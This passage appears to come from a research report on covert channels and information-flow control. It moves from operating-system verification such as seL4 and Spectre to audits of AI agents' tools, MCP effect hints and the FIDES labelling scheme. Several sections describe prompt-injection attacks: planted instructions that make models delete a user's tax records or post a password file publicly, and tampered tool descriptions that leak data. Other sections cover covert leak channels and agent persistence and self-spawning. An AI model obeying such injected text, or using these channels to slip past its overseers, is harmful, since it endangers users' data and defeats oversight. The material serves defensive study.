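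The proof was correct, but the model covered access to files and similar objects, and the quota was not one of them. Millen (1987) had already given the general reason, which is that computers contain sources of information besides the objects they control access to. Even an error message denying access to a file can reveal information.

Millen also reports problems with the models that came next. Information-flow models identified channels that did not exist, which researchers called "formal flows". Noninterference came closer to the real set of channels, but it applied to abstract machines, and analysts struggled to determine exactly what an observer of a real system could see. If they described the observer's view badly, they got formal flows again.

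People often asked whether anyone had used a covert channel outside a laboratory. According to Millen, Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, answered only "Yes" at a workshop. He gave no details, so his answer does not show how common such attacks were. An attacker would have to plant a malicious program next to the secret data and run a second program to receive the leak, without setting off alarms. The first step is easier against an AI agent, because the attacker can use prompt injection instead of planting a program.

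### What the seL4 proof covers

*seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) has the best result for any general-purpose kernel. It proved that a small kernel of the same name can enforce a policy on which programs may send information to which others. The proof applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, whereas earlier proofs of this kind applied to hand-written models. A computer checked every step.

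The system's designer divides the machine into *partitions*, each with its own memory and programs, and sets a policy for which partitions may pass information to which others. The researchers assume that all the programs are malicious, work together, and were written with knowledge of the kernel's code and the system's configuration. Under the theorem, a variant of noninterference, no partition can obtain another's contents through stored data unless the policy allows it.

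The proof is about the kernel's own code, which is short and does not change, so the researchers did not have to list the storage channels one by one or analyse the programs in the partitions.

The researchers worked mostly with an abstract specification of the kernel, because an earlier proof had shown that the C code does only what the specification allows. But code can satisfy a specification and still leak a secret. For example, if the specification lets the kernel return any unused number, the code could choose that number according to the secret. So wherever the specification left open a choice that programs could see, the researchers had to treat it as a possible channel and make the specification more precise.

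That work took about 23 person-months. The security proofs took another 26 and a new scheduler took 2, totaling roughly 51 person-months over 21 months. The earlier proof that the code matches its specification took about 25 person-years.

The work also exposed channels that were "initially surprising even to those who had worked with seL4 for years". In one, the kernel removes an object when the last reference to it is deleted, so what happens when one partition deletes its reference depends on whether another partition still has one. The developers had never explicitly considered this as a channel. They closed it by requiring a spare copy of every reference that crosses between partitions, kept where no partition can delete it.

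Murray and colleagues could prove the theorem only for a restricted configuration:

- The designer fixes the links between partitions at the start, and no partition can remove one later.
- Partitions take turns on a single processor according to a fixed timetable.
- Hardware devices cannot interrupt the processor, except for the timer, so programs have to keep checking them.
- Devices cannot write directly to memory.
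- Partitions cannot communicate through an external device.

The proof also assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code are correct.

A partition can hold an entire copy of Linux, so it could also hold an agent with a shell. The theorem would then limit what the agent could pass to other partitions on the same machine, but not what it sent over a network connection the designer had given it. Most of the bug-fixing assistant's channels use such a connection. The external-device condition would also fail if two partitions could reach the same website.

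Murray and colleagues describe a hardware version of the disk quota problem, in which the proof might still hold even though a storage channel exists. Somebody adapts the kernel to a processor with extra registers, which are small storage cells inside the processor, and forgets to clear them when the kernel switches partitions. The model can omit those registers if the kernel never reads them.

The largest exclusion is timing. The model does not describe in detail how long operations take, and the researchers named several timing channels still in the kernel, including shared caches. In *seL4 State of the Union* (2020), Heiser, one of the kernel's developers, wrote that the verification offers the best possible guarantee of spatial isolation but "says nothing about temporal isolation". Work on the original kind of guarantee has continued, and the seL4 Foundation reports that the company Proofcraft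 has completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two families of processor flaws, called Spectre and Meltdown. Both involve instructions that a processor starts early, while it waits for a slow step, because it may need them next. If it doesn't need them, it discards the results. But the discarded work can change what is in the *cache*, a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data. This affects how long later operations take, and the timing differences can reveal secret data.

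Analysts already knew that caches could leak information. Murray and colleagues had listed them five years earlier, and in 1993 Gligor had written that a complete analysis must include the hardware. But the models in common use had no row for the traces left by instructions whose results the processor had discarded. Processors had been running instructions early, before confirming they were needed, since the 1990s.

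The omission affected even careful programmers. *Granite* (2026), a paper on verifying processors, recounts that cryptographers had relied for years on *constant-time* programming, writing code whose running time does not depend on secrets. Spectre, Meltdown and later flaws invalidated the assumptions behind it, and researchers are still finding new flaws. An inventory can therefore be incomplete even after experts have studied a system for a long time and found nothing more to add.

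Spectre also changed which programs could be the sender. The older analyses looked for a malicious program that leaked data on purpose. *Time Protection*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group that created seL4, points out that Spectre can make even supposedly trustworthy code leak data.

One response is to provide a list of possible leaks with the hardware. *Granite* uses a *leakage contract*, a precise statement of what a processor's timing may reveal. Under the constant-time contract, for example, timing may reveal which memory addresses a program uses, which way its branches go, and the inputs to instructions that take a variable amount of time. Engineers then prove that the processor's digital design reveals nothing else through timing. This gives the programmer a list that is proven complete for timing, but the proof would not rule out a leak through power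 consumption.

### Time protection

The developers of seL4 have been working on a different response. Operating systems already stop one program from reading another's memory. *Time protection* would also stop it from learning anything through the time that operations take. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, describes three measures:

1. **Partition** the larger caches, so that each group of programs has its own share.
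2. **Flush** the smaller caches and other temporary state in the processor core whenever one group hands over to another, by writing fixed contents into them.
3. **Pad** the handover to a fixed length. Otherwise the time it takes could depend on what the previous group had been doing.

An operating system that did this would need a complete list of the hardware state that programs share, with a way to divide or reset each item, but not a list of every possible attack. Trustworthy Systems reports that an operating system cannot fully do this on present hardware, so processor makers would have to guarantee it in a new contract between hardware and software.

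The group's partners have built a processor instruction that performs the reset. In *fence.t.s* (2024), Wistoff, Heiser and Benini tested a version of it on a high-performance processor running an experimental seL4. Two test programs tried to communicate through various parts of the processor core, and the researchers checked whether the receiver's timings varied with the sender's secret. When the system ran the instruction at each handover, the variation disappeared in every part they tested. The instruction is supposed to protect all the temporary state in the core, but the tests covered only examples of that state, so they cannot show that it protects the rest.

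A proof would go further, but the researchers have not finished one. The project stopped when its Australian funding ran out and restarted in 2025 with money from Germany's Cyberagentur. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, July 2026) still described the proof as under way and relying "entirely on a new hardware–software contract". A task group is considering the reset instruction for RISC-V, an open standard for processors.

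Sison explained in September 2026 why the original plan had run into trouble. The researchers wanted the kernel's specification to record every memory address that the kernel touches while it works for a given partition. They would then prove that

addresses touched ⊆ addresses that belong to the partition,

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. But many of the existing proofs rely on steps that change nothing, and recording an address is a change. It affected the specification in more than 125 places. After the researchers had repaired some of the damage, more than 685 breakages remained in the older proofs. Adding one forgotten resource to a model can therefore mean redoing much of the work that came before, even for a kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines.

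### Limiting a channel that stays open

Evaluators tried to slow down channels they could not close. The Orange Book's guidelines, as Gligor summarises them, were to eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where possible, and to slow any that remained to 1 bit per second or less. Systems should also be able to audit the use of channels faster than 0.1 bits per second. Channels slower than that could be ignored. Millen recalls that the limits were "just guidelines", never requirements, and that they kept changing.

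To estimate a channel's bandwidth, the analyst assumes the worst case, in which no other program is running to interfere. One channel in Secure Xenix signaled each bit by whether a table of file records was full. On an IBM personal computer, it took on average 3.05 milliseconds to set the table and 12.1 to read it, plus 3 milliseconds for each of two switches between programs. Each bit therefore took 21.15 milliseconds, which gives a bandwidth of about 47 bits per second.

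This simple formula assumes that zeros and ones are equally common and take about the same time to send. Millen developed a more general method that counts messages. If *N*(*t*) different messages would take exactly *t* seconds to send, the capacity is

*C* = lim (log₂ *N*(*t*)) / *t* as *t* grows.

This method gives 47.63 bits per second for the same channel, almost equal to the simple estimate. The two methods can differ a lot when one symbol takes much longer to send than the other, as may happen after an engineer adds a delay to only some operations.

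Gligor describes several ways to reduce the rate. The system can delay the error it returns when a resource has run out, which has little effect on normal use because such errors are rare. It can assign identification numbers in random order instead of counting upwards. It can also give programs a slightly inaccurate clock, a technique called *fuzzy time*, which slowed one VAX computer by only 5 to 6%.

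How slow a channel must be to be acceptable depends on the secret. In one of Gligor's examples, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take more than three minutes to leak one image, and in an hour it would leak less than 0.2% of the collection. In another example, the secret is a 64-bit encryption key that is valid for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, which would have been acceptable under the guidelines, could leak the key in under eleven minutes. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that system.

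A limit of 1 bit per second would still let the bug-fixing assistant send one web address with ten freely chosen characters every minute, and no useful rate limit protects a secret that fits in a single bit.

The limits also applied to each channel separately. Gligor noted that the rates of channels used in parallel can add up, but the criteria neither required nor recommended that analysts account for this. Browne's three-output machine shows that even the sum of the separate rates can be too low.

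Auditing is a limited safeguard against covert channels. The same operation can be innocent or part of a covert channel, and auditors often cannot tell which from the records. Even when the records show that someone used a channel, auditors generally cannot learn what was sent, because the sender can encrypt it first.

US federal guidance still calls for organisations to identify potential covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. The requirement is control SC-31 in release 5.1 of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the government's main catalogue of safeguards. Its optional additions are testing some of the channels, measuring them in real use, and reducing their bandwidth to a limit the organisation chooses. According to NIST, eliminating covert channels completely is "usually not possible without significant performance impacts".

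CSF Tools' reference page *SC-31* shows that the control is not in the catalogue's standard sets for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so an organisation has to choose to add it. NIST recommends the analysis where information could cross between security domains, such as in a system that holds export-controlled data and connects to outside networks. An agent that can read customers' records and browse the web presents a similar risk.

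## What audits of agents' tools find

The analysts who searched secure operating systems for covert channels could usually read the source code. People auditing agents today often have only a list of tools, each with a name and a description written by its developer. Researchers have begun to test these lists by working out what the tools can do together and by comparing each tool's description with its code.

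### One agent's inventory of its own tools

In *Reachability, Not Observation*, published in September 2026, Yoshiaki Takashita of Waseda University's law school asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool its harness gave it in one session. The agent listed 143 tools, of which 43 were visible at the start and 100 appeared after it ran a search that loads more tool definitions. It also sorted the tools into ten classes of effect, based on their descriptions.

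The 100 later tools added no new classes of effect, although Takashita had expected them to. Takashita then tested a deny-list one class at a time, removing every tool declared to have that effect, except the shell, and checking whether the agent could still produce it.

| Class of effect | Tools at the start | Tools loaded later | Still reachable through the shell | Outlasts a context reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
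| Write a file in the sandbox | 3 | 3 | yes | no |
| Start a process | 1 | 3 | yes | no |
| Reach the network | 1 | 6 | yes | no |
| Read secrets in the environment | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| Change the repository | 1 | 7 | yes | yes |
| Change an external service | 12 | 28 | no | yes |
| Publish something | 1 | 9 | no | yes |
| Reach a person | 7 | 4 | no | yes |
| Start another agent | 6 | 0 | no | yes |
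| Act at a future time | 4 | 1 | no | yes |

The deny-list failed for five of the ten classes. It worked for the other five only because they need a credential that the shell did not have, such as an account to send messages from. That protection is fragile because the shell can read secrets. Removing the shell but no other tool closed only one class. An overseer who watched what crosses the machine's boundary would not depend on the tools' names.

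The last column shows what remains after the agent's working context is wiped. Six classes, containing 66 of the 143 tools, leave something that a later session could pick up. The scheduler goes furthest, because it lets the agent wake itself later with a message it has written. Takashita points out that removing every network tool would not eliminate any of the six classes.

That last result depends on the agent having classified network access as leaving no state. But a web request adds a line to the site's log, which a later session may be able to read. The two columns also interact, because an overseer who removed all the named tools for the six lasting classes would still leave the repository open to changes saved through the shell.

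Starting another agent is a single entry in the inventory, but the new agent has the same tools and can start more. If each agent makes *b* attempts and the harness approves each one independently with probability *p*, each agent starts *bp* others on average. The population is certain to die out only if *bp* is at most 1. With eight attempts per agent, the population can grow without limit if the harness approves more than one in eight. A cap on the total number of agents prevents this at any approval rate.

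All of this comes from one session with one product. Takashita calls the classification "a reading, not an audit". Nobody observed a reset, and the inventory leaves out the permission prompts that the harness applies to individual calls. It also relies on the tools' descriptions being true.

### Tracing paths through a program

Takashita also had a trading application whose safety document listed actions its AI component must never take, such as placing an order. The existing test searched one source file for forbidden strings, including `place_order`, which appeared nowhere in the code. The functions that placed and sold orders had other names and were not on any list.

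The replacement starts with a written map of which parts of the program may use which dangerous functions. A checker then builds the *call graph*, a record of which functions call which others, and follows every path from the places where untrusted input arrives. The check fails if a path reaches a function the map doesn't allow. It also fails if the code writes to a destination the map doesn't list, so nobody can add one without being noticed.

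Takashita planted eight holes in a copy of the program. Tracing paths found all eight, while searching for the listed strings found two. The six that the search missed included a renamed function, a call made through a helper, and a direct write to the account file. Writing the map also exposed an error in the safety document, which said the AI never bought anything without approval. One component did, though only with simulated money.

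The same checker did worse on a second program, a note-taking application with 38 exposed functions. It first reported that three of them could reach a dangerous capability. It had missed one way of sending messages between parts of the program and one way of writing library names, neither of which the trading application used. Takashita fixed both problems in an afternoon, and the repaired checker reported 11 functions. That count could still be too low if the checker has another gap. One person also wrote the programs and the checker and planted the holes.

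### Effect hints that bind nobody

Many tools come from outside the agent's own software. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a widely used standard for connecting them. A *server* offers tools, and a *host*, the application the user works in, runs the model and forwards its calls. Since March 2025 a server has been able to attach four hints to each tool, which the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains:

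- **Read-only:** the tool changes nothing. The default is no.
- **Destructive:** it may delete or overwrite things as well as add them. The default is yes.
- **Idempotent:** repeating the same call is safe. The default is no.
- **Open-world:** it deals with outside parties. The default is yes.

The default hints are cautious, so a tool with no hints counts as risky on every point. But nothing checks whether hints are accurate, so a server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. The specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), therefore requires hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked what use a host could make of a flag it cannot trust. The maintainers answered that each host should decide how much weight to give the hints. They recommend network controls or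 a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

Hints also describe tools one at a time. A tool that searches email may be harmless alone but dangerous in a session where the agent can also read web pages and send messages.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced what 41 open-source hosts and agent toolkits do by default when the model calls an ordinary MCP tool. In 39 of them, a hint that the tool is destructive has no effect. Seven of these prompt the user for confirmation with or without the hint, and 32 never do. Of the other two, Codex CLI uses the hints to determine whether to prompt, and Qwen Code uses a language model.

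Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools on registered servers have no confirmation step of their own (95% interval: 82 to 95%). Server and host developers tend to rely on each other to provide one. For example, the maker of one mapping server turned its confirmation off by default on the grounds that hosts already check destructive calls.

The researchers then planted an instruction in the output of a harmless tool, telling the model to delete a user's tax records. Four of five low-cost models carried it out in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. Some runs used a tool that required the setting `confirm=true`. This requirement did not reliably stop the models because they often supplied the setting themselves. They succeeded in 127 of 169 attempted deletions, although the planted text had not mentioned the setting.

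If hosts asked users to approve every tool not marked as safe, the share of application-tool pairs in which a destructive tool runs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining 5.4% involve destructive tools whose hints describe them as harmless. Users would also be interrupted more often. Among harmless tools that the researchers' software had flagged as possibly destructive, the share of pairs that trigger an approval request would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

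In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the declarations of 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers, without calling any of the tools. They found at least one hint on 74%, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hint fields on each. Among the remaining tools, 47% had no hints, and only about 3% were declared destructive.

### Declared effects against actual ones

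Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code directly. They count a tool as inconsistent if it does a different job from the one described, or if

actual effects ⊄ declared effects,

meaning that at least one thing it does is missing from the description. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, of which 17,030 had a description to check. A language model judged each pair twice, once with a prompt asking whether the two agreed and once with a prompt asking whether they conflicted. A further step settled the cases where the answers differed.

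The descriptions of 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those checked, didn't match their code, and these tools were spread over 35% of all the servers. The most common fault, in just over a third of them, was describing something the code didn't do. That can waste the agent's time but doesn't by itself add a channel. Other descriptions left out a function, described the wrong one or were too vague to show what the tool did. About a quarter of the mismatched tools, or 2.8% of all those checked, had undeclared side effects as their main fault. One was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was supposed to repeat a message back but added a secret key to its reply. Another was described as asking the user before submitting a trade but submitted it without asking.

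These counts are probably too high. In a test set of 400 real tools, the method wrongly flagged 8 of the 203 consistent ones. If that rate held across all 17,030 tools, roughly 600 of the 1,907 flagged tools would be false alarms, and the true share would be closer to 8%. Even so, an overseer who connects several servers has a fair chance of including a tool with a misleading description.

Reading code also works only if the scanner can parse the language it is written in. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a scanner that can search a server's code for risky patterns, or run the server in a sandbox, send it hostile inputs and record its file access, commands and network connections. On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the code search flagged two and missed the seven written in JavaScript, which it couldn't parse.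 The sandbox tests flagged all nine.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because five of the nine servers received exactly the same risk score, although their flaws ranged from prompt injection to outdated packages. The sandbox may have been picking up activity common to any running server, and the test included no harmless server for comparison. The scanner also reports risky capabilities without comparing them with what the server declares, so it helps an overseer draw up a list of channels but doesn't test an existing one.

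### Effects missing from the transcript

Overseers often review an agent by reading its transcript, which contains what the model wrote and what it saw. Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, measured how much a transcript can omit. They set up a task to trigger each of 52 known flaws in open-source software that agents depend on, and recorded everything from the user's request to the end of the run. In 51 cases the flaw had a real effect, such as reading a file outside the permitted folder.

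They then followed each effect upwards:

- 32 were still recognisable in what the model saw.
- 15 entered the tool's return path but disappeared before reaching the model. In nine cases the host removed or replaced the relevant text, and in six it lost the information while converting an image or embedded file.
- 4 never appeared in the tool's result at all.

A reviewer who saw only what the model was shown could have found at most 32 of the 51 flaws. Saving the results before the host processes them would raise that maximum to 47, and finding the last four would require watching the program or the resources it touched. The researchers triggered every flaw on purpose, so the proportions don't measure how often such effects occur in ordinary use.

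### Effects that nobody can confirm

An overseer might know every effect a tool can have and still not know which of them happened. Suppose the invoice assistant also pays bills, and a payment call times out. The money may or may not have moved. Trofimov and Novikov built a catalogue of eight ways in which effects can go wrong when every tool is a black box:

| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent retries an unanswered payment and pays twice. |
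| Missing effect | The agent assumes an unanswered payment worked and closes the order, but no money moved. |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a payment without knowing whether it happened. |
| Uncompensated residue | The agent abandons a trip, but the non-refundable flight remains. |
| Premature effect | A job offer goes out before approval, and approval is then denied. |
| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that another branch of the work had reserved and later released. |
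| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible edits made from the same version of a file. |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. |

The first three failures in the catalogue come from uncertainty about one call, the next three from the order of steps within a task, and the last two from other parties. The researchers conjecture that every failure their model can represent belongs to one of these three groups, but they do not claim that the catalogue is provably complete, because an outsider can react in unlimited ways.

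They also identify four things that software sitting above black-box tools cannot do:

1. **Settle an unanswered call safely.** Retrying risks a duplicate, assuming success risks a missing effect, refunding risks a refund for nothing, and giving up may leave the effect in place. Waiting avoids the choice but settles nothing. The tool itself has to provide an answer, for example through a status page.
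2. **Repair a clash between irreversible effects.** If the order of two actions matters and neither can be undone, something has to put them in order beforehand.
3. **Take back an outsider's reaction.** Withdrawing an offer doesn't reverse what the supplier did after reading it.
4. **Make several irreversible effects all-or-nothing.** A crash between booking the flight and booking the hotel leaves one without the other, unless both tools support a joint commitment.

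Trofimov and Novikov derive these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs for later. The MCP hints help very little with these limits. The idempotent hint marks a retry as safe, but it gives the server no way to recognise that two requests are the same payment. An overseer could sometimes check the bank balance before and after, but only with access to the account.

### Tools that change after the audit

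An inventory of tools also applies only to a particular date and set of credentials. An agent learns which tools an MCP server offers by requesting a list, and under the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), that list may vary with the permissions the caller presents. Overseers may therefore need separate inventories for two employees who use the same agent.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, points out that there is also no built-in way to confirm that a tool is still the one somebody approved. In one of its scenarios, a security team approves a server, and weeks later an attacker rewrites the description of its file-reading tool to include instructions for leaking data. Checking each tool's definition against a stored hash, or digital fingerprint, of the approved version would reveal that change, but not a change in the code of a remote service whose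 definition stayed the same.

*Skills*, packages of instructions and files that an agent loads when a task needs them, have the same problem in their dependencies. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice assistant. A user authorises a skill to pay one vendor. The skill relies on a helper, which updates itself from version 2.1 to 2.2. The new version contacts an analytics service and changes the recipient of the payment, while the skill's own files and signature remain valid.

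Zhu and Wang examined 549 public skills. Of the 526 that came with extra files, 21 named every one of them in full. They also found 67 skills with links leading outside their own folders. None of the 549 had a field declaring its dependencies, but this reflects the format as much as the people who wrote the skills, because the standard requires only a name and a description. The audit matched text literally, so it would count a skill as incomplete if its instructions mentioned a folder without listing the contents.

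The proposed remedy is to identify every component again just before each protected effect and stop if anything differs from what the user authorised. The guarantee assumes that the system can discover every relevant component and that every effect passes through its checkpoint, so the overseer must first be able to list all the components and channels.

### Effect contracts

Hints are too coarse for most of these purposes. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, suggest *effect contracts*, which would state for each operation what resources it may access, what data it may send, who may receive that data, and what it may change in other systems. Before a call, a checker would test whether

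effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the user permitted.

In one example, an assistant has permission to send one summary to Alice. The written policy limits it to exactly that, but the credential it receives reads only "may send mail". The mail service would therefore deliver the summary to Bob even though it checks the credential correctly. If a contract listed the recipient and the content, a checker could see that the credential permits more than the policy does.

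The checker will block legitimate work if a contract lists effects the tool never has, and approve things it shouldn't if the contract leaves effects out. A contract can also go out of date unnoticed, since a tool may start forwarding data to another company without changing its name or inputs. Zhou and Zhang propose combining program analysis, records of past runs and the developer's own description, marking whatever remains uncertain, and comparing versions to catch changes.

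Writing a simple contract for a tool takes little effort. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives each tool in a simulated office a contract that declares one of four effect types, whether repeating a call is safe, and a pattern for what the tool reads and writes. These declarations let a program replay an agent's calls and count 94 deletions and messages that nobody had confirmed, without a human or model judging them. But the researchers built the simulated tools themselves, so they knew the declarations were right.

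Someone has to find out what outside tools do. *Contract2Tool* (2026) attempts to learn a tool's preconditions and effects from observable evidence, because earlier systems usually assumed that a contract stating them was available. *ETAS* (2026), a programming language for agents, has a compiler that checks which effects an agent may request and in what order. For example, it can stop a code-review agent from requesting a change before approval. Its rules apply to the request and are the same whether the host applies the change or only simulates it, so they can't establish what an outside service does afterwards.

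### What developers disclose and what the law requires

The companies that build agents are best placed to describe what their products can affect. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) gathered public information on 30 prominent agents. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries, and they found safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, for only four agents. The companies may have done safety work that they didn't publish. The researchers gave them four weeks to correct the entries. According to the index's *Further Details* page, 23% had responded by the time of publication, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

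Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules don't require a list of every channel through which a system acts. A log could serve all three purposes and still omit a request to a web address containing ten characters of a customer's record, if nobody had recognised such requests as a risk.

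The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that fixes bugs in invoicing software would probably belong to neither group.

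## Labelling data as it moves through an agent

Even an accurate list of tools doesn't distinguish a harmless email from a leak, because the same tool sends both. The two differ in the data they contain, which information-flow control tracks with labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that does this for AI agents. Several designs from 2026 build on FIDES or compare their results with it.

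### Labels and the rule for combining them

Dorothy Denning set out the underlying idea in 1976. The labels form a *lattice*, which means that some are more restrictive than others and that any two have a *join*: the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Anything computed from several inputs takes the join of their labels. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*),

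where ⊔ stands for the join. Data may flow only to places whose label is at least as restrictive as its own.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The *confidentiality* label records who may see the data and, in the simplest version, is either public or secret. The *integrity* label records whether an attacker could have influenced the data and is either trusted or untrusted. When data is combined, public and secret give secret, and trusted and untrusted give untrusted. The least restrictive pair of labels is therefore (trusted, public), and the most restrictive is (untrusted, secret).

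A confidentiality label can also be a list of readers. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. A summary of both could reveal the contents of either, so only people who may read both documents may read the summary:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Lists of possible writers combine by union instead. If the same two groups could have edited the two documents, any of the four people could have influenced the summary, so its integrity label is {A, B, C, D}.

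Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies the reader rule to a mistake that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the reply could go ahead. The rule is stricter than necessary, since the agent would have to ask even if its reply to Marco never mentioned sales.

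### A check before every call

FIDES adds labels to the ordinary agent loop in four places:

1. **Tool results bring labels in.** A web page might arrive as (untrusted, public) and a customer's record as (trusted, secret). The user's request and the developer's instructions normally start as (trusted, public).
2. **The model's output takes the join of everything in its context.** Working out which parts of a prompt influenced a given sentence is difficult, so FIDES assumes that all of them did.
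3. **A policy check comes before each tool call.** Ordinary software compares the labels with the tool's policy and blocks any call that fails.
4. **The tool passes labels on.** The result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and everything the tool may read. Everything the tool may write takes the same label.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The *trusted action* policy permits a consequential call only if both its arguments and the decision to make it are trusted. The *permitted flow* policy allows data to be sent only if every recipient may read it. With only the second policy, an attacker could still steer the agent but could not make it send data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

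Neither policy requires anyone to recognise a prompt injection. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A malicious report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. Even if the model follows these instructions, the file's contents arrive labelled "private". The comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment.

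The basic scheme has a weakness, because restrictions accumulate. If the invoice assistant reads one page of library documentation, its context becomes untrusted, and the trusted action policy then stops it from saving its repair to the repository. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, call this *label creep* and warn that it can make agents unusable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labelling smaller parts of the context separately, or replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. It also describes two long-established kinds of exception. *Declassification* releases selected secret data, and *endorsement* treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose.

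### Hiding data from the main model

FIDES avoids label creep mainly by keeping restrictive data out of the main model's context. When a tool returns something that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a *variable* and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents when it makes the call.

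Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the top three emails and send the summary to a colleague. Emails come from outside, so they count as untrusted. A basic agent reads them, its context becomes untrusted, and the trusted action policy blocks the message. FIDES handles the task differently:

1. The main model asks for three emails. FIDES puts them in a variable called `#read_emails_0`.
2. The main model asks a second, *quarantined* model to summarise that variable. This model has no tools. Its summary goes into another variable, `#query_llm_0`, with the label "untrusted".
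3. The main model asks the messaging tool to send `#query_llm_0` to the colleague.

The main model never receives the text of the emails or the summary, so the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient both come from a trusted context. The policy for the messaging tool can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. This follows Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern from 2023, except that FIDES hides only data that would change the context's label. The main model can still open a variable if necessary, but doing so taints everything it does afterwards.

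An attacker who wrote one of the emails can still spoil the summary, for example by telling the quarantined model to return an empty one. Requiring the message to be trusted as well would block this attack, but the agent could then no longer do the task.

In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a secondary agent that has read untrusted data can keep its tools, because the labels determine which calls it can still make. The Dual LLM pattern is therefore a special case of this scheme.

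### How much a short answer can carry

Some tasks can't be done if the main model receives no information from the data. For example, if the user asks the agent to check the emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the main model needs information about whether the emails contain a request.

Costa and colleagues propose having the quarantined model answer in a restricted format, such as "yes" or "no". *Constrained decoding* stops the model from generating anything outside that format. FIDES can then add the format to the data's label. A policy might let the agent create a calendar event based on a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted emails, but not based on free text from the same emails.

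If the format allows *n* different answers, one answer carries at most log₂ *n* bits:

| Permitted output | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 bit |
| One choice from three tasks | 1.58 bits |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 bits, or 1,048,576 distinguishable values |
| Free text of any length | no fixed limit |

Joining two yes-or-no labels produces another yes-or-no label, so twenty answers together look no riskier than one. An overseer who wants to limit the total information has to count the questions separately. Twenty answers can carry twenty bits, about as much as three freely chosen characters in a web address. That leaves very little room for a written instruction, but it is enough to select one of a million prearranged instructions, if the agent would act on them.

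Even a one-bit answer can do damage if the question is important. An attacker whose email makes the quarantined model answer yes to "Has the manager approved this payment?" doesn't need to get any other text to the main model.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications. It contains 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, and the researchers paired each task with every goal from the same application. The simulated attacker knew the agent's tools and planted instructions in data the agent would read. The tested version of FIDES did not include constrained decoding, so the results do not measure the effect of limiting answers to a few bits.

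With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES, which could still read its variables and act on their contents. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected these by hand and rejected them. Across the agents tested, the scoring sometimes counted an attack as successful when the software had blocked the call or the policies permitted the message. So no attack broke the policies, but attackers may still have influenced the output.

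The choice of labels also helped, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This tests enforcement cleanly, but an overseer of a real agent doesn't know in advance where attacks will arrive.

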